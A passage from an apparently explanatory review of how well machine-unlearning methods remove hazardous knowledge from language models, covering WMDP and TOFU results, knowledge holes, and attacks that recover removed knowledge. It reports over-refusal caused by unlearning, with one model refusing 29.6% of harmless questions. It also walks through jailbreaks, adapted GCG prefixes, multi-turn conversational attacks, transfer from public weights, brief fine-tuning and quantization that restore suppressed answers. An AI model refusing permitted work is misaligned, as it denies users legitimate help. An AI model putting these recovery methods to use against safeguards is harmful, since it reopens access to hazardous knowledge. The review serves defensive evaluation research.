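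A method can even score well without changing the model. Thaker and colleagues built a filter for TOFU that refuses if it finds a forgotten author's name in the question or answer. It made the right choice at least 99.7% of the time. For WMDP, they trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to tell hazardous questions from MMLU questions. On the other half, the classifier lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, and left its MMLU virology score at 49.4%, close to the original 52.4%. The filter did worse than RMU on cybersecurity, but its biology results make it look like the better unlearning method, even though all of the knowledge is still in the weights.

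Filters of this kind can also rely on incidental features of the test. The ECO method detects hazardous questions and scrambles them before the model processes them. Thaker and colleagues found that its WMDP classifier relied on the word "college", which the testing software put in the heading above many MMLU questions but never above WMDP ones. Once they removed the heading, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance.

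### Knowing the answer and doing the work

Even a score free of all these problems would measure only knowledge, and making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably can't help much, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities that WMDP doesn't test, such as using tools and interpreting images.

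The best available evidence on practical ability is a randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants, reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. Of the participants who had help from language models, 5.2% achieved the trial's primary outcome, compared with 6.6% of those who did not have that help. Models were already good at questions like WMDP's by then, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2% on the biology part in 2024. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that a high score translates directly into success in the laboratory.

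The trial doesn't support much more than that. If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages amount to roughly four successes against five, too few to rule out a real benefit or disadvantage. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial also didn't test unlearning, so it doesn't show whether lowering a model's WMDP score would have changed what the participants could do.

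Li and colleagues reasonably answer the objection that laboratory work is the real obstacle. Automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, and some kinds of knowledge help people get around a lack of equipment or materials. This is a good reason to care about knowledge, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a fall from 64% to 31% into a reduction in risk.

### What the MMLU average hides

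Unlearning is also supposed to leave the model's other capabilities intact, and the usual evidence is a steady MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to philosophy, most of them unrelated to viruses or hacking. If every subject counted equally, a model could lose 26 points in one and its average would fall by less than half a point.

RMU does something like this in virology and computer security, as CUT did:

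| % correct, before → after RMU | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

After removal, two of the three models score at or slightly below chance on introductory virology. Li and colleagues regard this as a failure of precision, since they wanted to preserve that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their own test of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. If they are right, some of the lost knowledge was meant to be removed. To settle this, researchers need safe questions from just outside the removed topic. WMDP++, a later extension of WMDP, adds such questions.

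Separate tests for forgetting and retention also miss how a model handles a prompt that involves both. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. A model that had never trained on the forgotten author made up an answer to that question and answered the other correctly. The model that had learned to say "I don't know" refused the whole prompt, while the model using ECO answered both questions correctly. Gradient ascent scores worse on the standard test but was the most stable of the three methods they compared.

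They were also the first to swap a wrong MMLU option for the name of the COVID-19 virus. In their experiment, the RMU model's overall accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance, a much larger drop than Huu-Tien and colleagues later measured. The two groups may have used RMU at different strengths. Neither test involves an attacker, and an ordinary user could easily mention a virus in a question about something else.

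### Searching for knowledge holes

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked directly for this kind of damage. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question, not covered by the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They used open-ended questions because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without being able to write a coherent answer. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

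Ko and colleagues looked for holes in two ways. For the first, they took five keywords from each of 200 biology texts in the forget corpus and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword. They removed any question that was invalid or that the forget texts could help answer. This left 105 of the 1,000 questions. They call these 105 the adjacent questions.

The second search was adaptive. They used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions, with the highest reward for a valid question that made the unlearned model produce gibberish. They kept the questions that earned the top reward, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates. This left 75, which they call latent questions.

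| RMU on Zephyr-7B | Before | After | Share of answers with the lowest grade, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent questions (average grade) | 7.85 | 4.50 | 45.7% |
| Latent questions (average grade) | 7.75 | 1.04 | 98.7% |
| MT-Bench (average grade) | 7.26 | 6.96 | – |
| MMLU (% correct) | 58.5 | 57.4 | – |

The 98.7% figure shows that a search can find dozens of varied, harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model can't answer at all. One asks how virology relates to fields such as medicine and molecular biology. The latent questions were chosen because the unlearned model had already failed on them, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in general.

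The 45.7% figure is more informative because nobody selected the adjacent questions based on whether this model failed them. Almost half of the harmless questions built around keywords from the forget texts got the worst possible grade, while the MMLU score changed by about one point. This also fits the backdoor account of RMU, since the keywords are likely triggers. The damage could be even larger, because the biology corpus consists of scientific papers with plenty of harmless content, and the filter removed any question that those papers could help answer, including safe ones.

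Other methods left holes too. Ko and colleagues tested three of them on a different model and a forget set of 50 harmful question-and-answer samples. The share of adjacent questions that got the lowest grade ranged from 31.7% with NPO to 75.2% with a form of gradient ascent. The forget sets and starting models differ, so these figures don't show whether NPO causes less damage than RMU.

Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model they had unlearned with LLMU by finding the holes and teaching it the missing answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the failed questions, none of the adjacent ones got the lowest grade any more. But the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10%, and to 90% with a different training loss. A fresh search also found new holes in both repaired models.

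Ko and colleagues then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. This kept harmful answers at zero, but in each round the search found a new set of harmless questions, and the model got the lowest grade on 87% to 95% of them. The model improved only partly on the questions they had added.

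## Does unlearned knowledge stay out of reach of adversarial prompts?

Early results suggested that unlearned knowledge does stay out of reach of adversarial prompts. Li and colleagues reported that RMU withstood GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated attack that uses white-box access to a model's internals to search for text that makes the model comply with a request. Anyone could paste the resulting text into a chat window. If an attacker with white-box access can't find a working prompt, someone who can only type prompts seems even less likely to find one.

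### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested whether a model that unlearns some dangerous answers also stops giving others. (This is a different group from the one that designed NPO.) They trained models on 100 of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for testing safeguards, pairing each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful and used no jailbreaks in training. Then they attacked the models using the other 100 requests.

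Their refusal training was supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with no harmful answers in the training data. Their unlearning methods included RMU and one they call Safe Unlearning, which is close to NPO but adds a term that teaches the model to refuse. Without that term, the models responded to harmful requests with meaningless repeated text.

| Llama-3.1-8B, % of unseen requests that got a harmful reply | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
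|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 25.0 | 67.8 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Refusal training | 17.0 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| DPO, strong setting | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 0 |

AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR search automatically for a prompt that works, and PAIR needs only black-box access. In a prefilling attack, the attacker starts the model's answer with words of agreement. An LLM judge with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% decided whether each reply was harmful.

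Refusal training barely helped against the automated attacks, while the unlearning methods stopped most of them. The results for Mistral-7B were similar but less consistent. GCG succeeded on 84% of unseen requests after refusal training and 5% after Safe Unlearning, but PAIR still succeeded on 26% after Safe Unlearning and 52% after RMU. Unlearning also outperformed refusal training on three Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

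Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent requests and answers. A jailbreak moves a request's activations far from those of the plain version, so a model that has learned to refuse the plain version may not recognise the jailbroken one. Harmful answers are much more alike. In the original Llama model, their activations formed a cluster separate from those of harmless answers, and many of the harmful answers shared phrases and steps. Training against 100 of them therefore affected the rest too, which the researchers call a ripple effect.

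This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't suggest that the knowledge is gone. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin one harmful answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to about one in 60 billion, but it stayed at 0.93 for an answer about Japanese business etiquette. The model clearly still had the word and had learned when not to use it, and the same could be true of the facts in the harmful answers. Training on answers about theft also seems unlikely to delete facts about explosives. It could more easily teach the model to recognise that an answer is turning harmful and to stop.

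The DPO results are also evidence against removal. DPO teaches refusal, yet one version that lowered the probability of harmful answers especially strongly did about as well as Safe Unlearning. So the advantage over supervised refusal training may come from training against harmful answers, whether or not this removes any knowledge.

Safe Unlearning caused more refusals of harmless questions than refusal training did, mainly in Llama. Of 250 harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, Llama refused 29.6% after Safe Unlearning and 4.4% after refusal training, while Mistral refused 7.2% and 5.6%. Both models kept harmless knowledge of related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works, and gave useful answers to 97% (Llama) and 99% (Mistral) of 100 questions about them.

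PAIR's remaining successes were often on open-ended requests, such as for a persuasive article with a hateful or false conclusion. Such an article can be written in many ways, so there is no fixed set of facts for the model to unlearn. Hazardous biology depends more on specific knowledge, so this weakness probably matters less there.

A low rate of harmful replies is good evidence that these attacks failed. It is weaker evidence about what knowledge remains in the model, because the judge counts gibberish as a safe reply, and none of the attacks was designed for unlearned models.

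### An attack designed for unlearning

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues explain why ordinary GCG would fail against RMU even if the model retained all the hazardous knowledge. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its answer in a chosen way, on the assumption that it will then continue to help. RMU disrupts the model earlier, as soon as a hazardous word appears in the question. When they gave an RMU model the opening of a correct answer, it still continued with gibberish. This early disruption probably also explains why prefilling failed completely against RMU on Llama in the HarmBench tests.

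They therefore adapted the attack to search for a prefix that keeps the model from reacting to the hazardous words in the question. They had white-box access to the unlearned model and used the original model as a guide. They ran the search on only six WMDP questions, then put the resulting prefix before every biology question in the benchmark.

| Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | % correct, no attack | % correct, optimised prompt | Recovery fraction | Recovery fraction in chat format |
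|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | – | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The ordinary attack had failed against RMU, but the adapted version of the attack recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy, more than it recovered after refusal training. Attackers who could do more than write prompts recovered nearly all the accuracy that RMU had removed. Changing the model's activations raised the score to 64.7%, and briefly training the model on ten texts from the retain set raised it to 61.6%.

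NPO did best in this test, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply than the other two methods, but the evidence is thin. Their NPO model lost more general ability than the RMU model, scoring 52.1% on MMLU compared with 57.1%, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. The ranking also changed when they repeated the test with Zephyr's chat formatting, where the attack recovered slightly more knowledge from the NPO model than from the refusal-trained one.

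The effects were similar but smaller in cybersecurity, where the attack raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 35.3%. The original model scored only 42.6%, so the attack recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

#### Right letters and fluent answers

These scores, like all WMDP scores taken from answer letters, don't measure whether an attacker would get a usable written answer. Łucki and colleagues examined this by comparing 24 attack texts for the RMU model. Among the weaker texts, those that recovered more accuracy also tended to restore more fluent writing. But the texts with the highest accuracy didn't always produce the most fluent answers, and some made the model chat normally while confidently giving wrong answers.

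An LLM judge could therefore count a fluent but false answer as a successful attack, or count gibberish as a failed one even though the model gives the correct letter the highest probability. This makes the HarmBench and WMDP results easier to reconcile, because unlearning can greatly reduce the number of harmful replies a judge finds even if adversarial prompts can still recover most of the multiple-choice answers.

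The model's multiple-choice answers are better evidence than the judge's assessments of whether the knowledge is still there. There were more than a thousand questions and the attack text was the same for all of them, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. It might have helped the model exploit clues in the options, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected of a different attack on multiple-choice questions, so some of the recovered accuracy may not reflect knowledge of biology.

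### Five methods under several attacks

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) introduced WMDP++, which adds attacks and boundary questions to the original WMDP benchmark. They compared RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it doesn't work against training on the retain set.

They used the adapted form of GCG and two conversational black-box attacks. The Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) puts invented earlier turns before the question, and Crescendo leads up to it gradually over several turns. The worst-case score is the highest accuracy that any of the three attacks reached. They also tried PAIR but dropped it because the attacking model kept putting the answer, or hints about it, into its prompts, which would make an unlearned model appear to have retained knowledge that the prompt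 had supplied.

Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the boundary questions by identifying 25 subjects in each field of WMDP and writing four safe questions on each. A human expert checked the 100 cybersecurity questions. Only language models checked the 100 biology questions, because reviewing them would have taken too much of specialists' time.

| WMDP++ biology, % correct | Plain question | Worst of three attacks | Recovery fraction | MMLU | Boundary questions |
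|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 69.1 | – | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.07 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 0.44 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 0.62 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 0.79 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 0.84 | 53.8 | 38 |
| **Zephyr-7B**, original | 65.9 | – | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 0.14 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 0.70 | 52.8 | 28 |
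| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 0.65 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | −0.21 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 0.47 | 52.7 | 36 |

Scores without an attack are a poor guide to scores under attack. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO looked almost equally successful without an attack, scoring 25.0% and 26.1%. Under attack, RMU rose only to 28.1%, but SimNPO rose to 60.1%, within nine points of the original model.

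The original Llama model scored 44.4% in cybersecurity. SimNPO's score rose from 27.6% to 38.7% and OrthoGrad's from 27.6% to 40.0%, while RMU's stayed at 26.6%.

#### Robust or broken?

On Llama, RMU appears to resist attack best, partly because the unlearned model can answer little at all. It got 26 of the 100 biology boundary questions right, about what guessing would produce, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points. On high-school and college biology, its score fell from 74.7% to 37.9%. The version unlearned on cybersecurity did even worse, scoring 23.0% on the whole of MMLU.

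RMU can do less damage than this. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used the version released by Li and colleagues, which still scored 57.6% on MMLU. They chose the settings for Llama themselves and set $\alpha$ to 5, whereas Huu-Tien and colleagues used 1,200 for Zephyr. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term in both cases, that term counted far less on Llama, which would explain why the model lost so much general ability.

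General damage probably isn't the whole explanation, though. SimNPO did just as much harm to Llama, with an MMLU score of 37.1% and a boundary score of 29%, yet the attack brought back most of its hazardous knowledge. The damage from RMU may be harder to undo with a prompt, or the attack may have been weaker against it. Running MMLU with the attack text in place would show whether the text also restores the SimNPO model's general ability.

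Diamant and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for PhD-level boundary questions, but the original Llama model answered every biology question correctly, despite scoring only 60.1% on MMLU. The questions may be easier than intended, or the wrong options may be easy to spot, which is a common weakness of questions written by language models. The fall in accuracy from 100% to 26% is still strong evidence of disruption, but it is weaker evidence of how much expert-level help with biology a vaccine researcher would lose.

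Zephyr still had much of the boundary knowledge it appeared to lose after unlearning with ELM. The unlearned model scored 28% on the boundary questions alone and 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. A few examples couldn't have taught the model that much biology, so unlearning must have mostly disrupted its ability to answer.

#### The same model and two very different results

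Diamant and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues both attacked the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B with what both call enhanced GCG. Without an attack, they measured similar scores, 31.7% and 29.9% respectively. With the attack, Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4%, a recovery fraction of 0.14, while Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9%, a recovery fraction of 0.70. Because the weights are the same, the difference must come from how they ran the attack or scored the answers.

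One visible difference is a setting that favours natural-sounding attack text. Łucki and colleagues dropped it because it wasn't relevant to their test, while Diamant and colleagues list it among their settings. Requiring such text rules out many strings that might work better. Neither group tested how much the setting matters, so it is only a possible cause.

The amount of searching could also matter. The 24 texts that Łucki and colleagues compared varied widely in how much accuracy they recovered, and the 53.9% came from the best one. Someone who ran the same search fewer times could easily get a much weaker text.

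The question format might also explain the gap between the two papers. Łucki and colleagues found texts that worked with Zephyr's chat formatting but not without it, or the other way round, with accuracy differing by up to 20 points. In one case, accuracy was 51.4% with the formatting and 31.2% without it. Searching for a text in one format and scoring it in the other would be enough to produce a similar gap.

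Whatever the cause, the higher figure is the better guide to how much the model still knows, because a weaker attack can miss knowledge that a stronger one recovers. With 53.9% in place of 36.4%, RMU would no longer be the most robust method on Zephyr and would be about level with ELM (54.1%) and NPO (51.7%). The higher figure also makes the 28.1% for RMU on Llama less convincing, since Diamant and colleagues used their version of the attack there too.

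#### A worst case that is better than no attack

After unlearning with SimNPO, Zephyr answered 45.6% of the plain biology questions correctly but only 41.4% in the supposed worst case. A true worst case can't be lower than the plain score, because an attacker can always skip the attack and ask the question plainly.

The three attacks on this model reached 41.4% (GCG), 33.5% (Crescendo) and 27.8% (DIA). The reported worst case is the highest of these, so Diamant and colleagues seem to have left plain questions out of the maximum. Including them would raise the worst case to 45.6% and the recovery fraction from −0.21 to 0. The cybersecurity results contain the same error on a smaller scale, with 34.0% for plain questions and 33.5% for the reported worst case.

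The correction doesn't change SimNPO's rank among the methods on Zephyr, but it does change what its score means, because the attacks recovered nothing and made the model worse at answering. SimNPO had also removed much less knowledge before the attacks. The original model scored 65.9%, and the unlearned model still answered nearly half of the questions correctly, so an attacker would have little need for a jailbreak.

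The worst case also leaves out a simpler way of recovering the knowledge. In a separate test, Diamant and colleagues put other questions and their answers before each WMDP question. When these came from ordinary high-school and college biology, ELM on Zephyr scored 55.8%, higher than its worst case of 54.1%. The "worst case" is therefore only the highest score from the attacks the researchers chose to count.

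### What attackers can do without the weights

Most recoveries of unlearned knowledge so far came from attackers who could inspect the model. Shankar and colleagues expect methods that only suppress behaviour to resist casual black-box attackers, but not determined ones who search systematically. The evidence on black-box attacks fits this expectation fairly well, with some important exceptions.

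Łucki and colleagues tried simple jailbreaks on the RMU model by hand. They paraphrased questions to avoid likely trigger words, translated them into less common languages, and put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. None of these methods worked well. Diamant and colleagues had similar results when they used DIA and Crescendo on five unlearned Llama models, none of which scored above 26% on biology.

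Some of these attacks seem to have failed because the model broke down rather than because it resisted them. SimNPO on Llama scored the same 24.67% under both conversational attacks and with all three sets of example questions, which suggests that the model had collapsed and was picking the same letter every time. If so, the longer prompts caused the collapse, and we can infer little from the scores about the model's knowledge of biology.

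ELM on Zephyr is the clearest exception. Crescendo raised its biology score from 26.6% to 54.1%, more than GCG did with full access to the model. Starting the conversation with ordinary biology questions worked slightly better, recovering about 74% of the lost accuracy. Any user could do this, and a filter would have no obvious reason to block harmless exam questions. The same approach raised ELM's score on Llama only from 33.2% to 39.1%, so the severity of the weakness varies by model.

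Automated attacks may also miss weaknesses that people would find. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested models against people who attacked them over several turns of conversation. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences for which the reported success rates of automated single-turn attacks were in single digits. They also recovered dual-use biology knowledge from unlearned models. This matters for developers who offer an unlearned model only through a chat interface, because a person can change tactics in ways that a fixed script like DIA can't.

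#### Preparing an attack on another model

An attacker who can't inspect the target model may be able to prepare the attack on a different one. Łucki and colleagues did this by changing the spelling of WMDP questions. Random changes had little effect on the RMU version of Zephyr, but when the researchers used that model's activations to choose the changes, its accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. These questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that the researchers hadn't used to prepare them, by up to 29%.

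Yuan, Jin and colleagues studied a similar problem with harmless knowledge in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*. They used NPO to make ten copies of Llama-3-8B each forget a different real-world subject, such as the author J.K. Rowling. They ran an automated search, similar to GCG, for text to add to the end of a question. The attacker could use the unlearned model during the search in one version of the test, but only the original model in the other.

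The attack worked almost equally well in both versions. It was strongest when the attacker had the test questions, raising the score by as much as 15.25 points. It was weaker when the attacker prepared it with other questions, whether on the same subject or different ones, but it still did better than questions GPT-4 wrote to get around the unlearning.

The headline figure of 55.2% appears to be a score for how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces under attack, not the share of questions for which the attack recovers knowledge, as reported. In the main experiments, models unlearned with NPO already scored 40.3% on this measure without an attack, down from 76.9% before unlearning. Much of the 55.2% therefore reflects knowledge that was still accessible after unlearning without an attack.

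The finding about access is more important. Even if a developer keeps an unlearned model closed, an attacker can use the original model to prepare prompts for it if the original is public. This wouldn't work in the same way if the company had never released the original weights. It is also unclear how well a result about famous people carries over to hazardous biology.

#### Training against the attack

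Yuan and colleagues also tried to make unlearning more robust by attacking the model during training. Searching for a new prompt at every step would be slow, so they change the model's activations directly. For gradient ascent, the aim is roughly

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa} \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x,\delta)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the activations at one layer, and $\kappa$ limits its size. The inner step looks for the change that makes the forgotten answer $y$ most probable. The outer step adjusts the weights to make that answer improbable even with that change. Yuan and colleagues applied the same idea to NPO and called the result AdvNPO.

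Without an attack, AdvNPO lowered the score on forgotten subjects to 15.5%, compared with 40.3% for NPO. It also did more damage to neighbouring knowledge, lowering that score from 87.6% to 63.3%, while NPO lowered it to 75.1%. Under the prompt attack, the score rose nearly twice as much for the NPO models as for the AdvNPO models. When the attacker could use only the original model to prepare the prompts, the attack raised AdvNPO's score only slightly, however long the search ran.

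## Is the knowledge gone from the weights or only hidden?

When an adversarial prompt fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the attacker may not have found the right prompt. Relearning tests are meant to distinguish these cases by training the unlearned model a little more and then asking the hazardous questions again.

The result's meaning depends on what the new training text contains. If the model gets a fact right after training on text that neither states the fact nor allows anyone to infer it, the fact must already have been in the weights, and the training only made it accessible again.

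Many relearning tests retrain the model on part of the forget set, so if its score rises, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. Counting the training steps doesn't help much, since nobody knows how many steps a model that lacked the knowledge would need. Huu-Tien and colleagues' result is better evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, because they restored hazardous biology knowledge by training on texts about cybersecurity.

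### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ is the trained model's weights and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training texts would contain that year instead, and the trained weights would be slightly different. After a perfect removal, nobody could tell from the weights which year was the true one. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

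Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They make the model unlearn all of the facts, retrain it on most of them, and test it on the rest. Retraining can undo whatever was hiding the facts, but it can't teach the model the ones held out for the test.

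Suppose there are 100 such facts, each with a four-option question. The researchers unlearn all 100, retrain on 80 and test on the other 20. A model that lacks the 20 facts should get about 5 of the questions right by guessing, however well it has learned the 80. If the unlearned model gets 5 right before retraining and 14 after, the extra correct answers can't have come from the 80 facts, so most of the 20 must still have been in the weights.

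Deeb and Roger measure the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the unlearned model answers 14 of 20 questions correctly after retraining and the original answers 16, the recovery rate is 14/16, or 87.5%. Their main finding is a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method they tested on knowledge from pretraining.

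The 88% is therefore a share of the original model's whole score, including the part a model could get by guessing. A model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 5/16, or 31%. The recovery fraction, which counts only the accuracy lost in unlearning, would be (14 − 5)/(16 − 5), or 0.82, which is still a large recovery.

#### What came back

The real tests used 785 questions from each dataset, with 628 for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They presented the facts as plain statements during unlearning but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since real forgetting shouldn't depend on the format. They chose settings under which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other knowledge.

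Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining. One contained questions about the years of twentieth-century events, and another used unrelated groups of MMLU subjects. The third was WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill.

Retraining also restored most of the accuracy on questions about years, which is the best evidence that it does more than teach test-taking. For example, one question is when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, and the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. No option is longer than the others or sounds wrong, so answering reliably requires knowing the year.

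Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts. When Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain term until the model's accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still restored a high score on the years the model was supposed to forget.

After unlearning, a model might infer the missing facts from related ones it is shown. This could explain some recoveries in a subject such as virology, where facts are closely connected. It is a poor explanation for the recovered dates here, because knowing the year of one event barely helps a model infer the exact year of another.

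#### Where removal seemed to work

The fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years. No model could know these pairs from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning with RMU, retraining again recovered most of the accuracy. With the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so retraining recovered little or none of the knowledge.

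This exception makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that the test doesn't find hidden knowledge in every case. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. An earlier version of the dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and retraining with that version recovered the facts. The result changed after a reviewer's question prompted the researchers to find and fix the duplicates.

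The exception adds to the doubts about TOFU, which also tests the unlearning of fine-tuned knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they had only one dataset of fine-tuned knowledge.

They also tested whether retraining could recover knowledge they knew was still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular facts rather than the whole topic. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

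A low score after retraining would be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a high score would be that it was only hidden. Each fact could be hidden separately, so that uncovering some would leave the others hidden. The design also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing code would be hard to divide into independent pieces. Much of WMDP's cybersecurity section tests such skills.

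### How little retraining it takes

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared many more methods and attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each. They added one model released by another group, for a total of 65. They tested each model against 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

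The table shows the best version of each of five of the methods. Representation rerouting trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text away from their original direction, and TAR is built to resist retraining.

| Llama-3-8B, WMDP biology | % correct, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction, tampering | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
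| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.70 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 1.02 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.91 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

The recovery fractions for the other three methods were between 0.84 and 0.88. Only TAR resisted the tampering, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely hold a conversation. Representation rerouting initially reduced the hazardous-knowledge score to near chance with hardly any loss elsewhere, but tampering brought the score back to within four points of the original.

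Che and colleagues say that all their retraining took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. Some runs used papers from the forget set, which could have taught the model the hazardous material again. The recovery fractions in the table may partly reflect this relearning.

Their shortest attack, a single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, is much better evidence. It raised scores by more than 25 points for models from six of the eight methods. So little training could hardly teach a model expert virology. Better test-taking probably doesn't explain the whole gain either. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set of biology questions, while a gain of more than 25 points would lift even the lowest starting score in the table, 24%, above 49%.

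### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered knowledge without any further training. (This group is separate from the designers of NPO and of Safe Unlearning.) Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper computers. In its simplest form, each weight $w$ moves to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

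$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits per weight, and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step size is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning changed a weight from 3 to 7, both values would round to 0 with 4 bits, and the change would disappear. With 8 bits, they would round to about 3.1 and 6.3, so most of the change would remain.

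Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, because large changes would damage the rest of the model. A common benchmark for unlearning uses a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, about thirty times smaller than the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B. Many of the unlearned model's weights therefore match the original model's when both are rounded to 4 bits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on the *Harry Potter* novels. They scored how closely a model's continuation of a passage matched the book, with 100 being an exact match.

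| *Harry Potter*, match with the text | Normal precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 |
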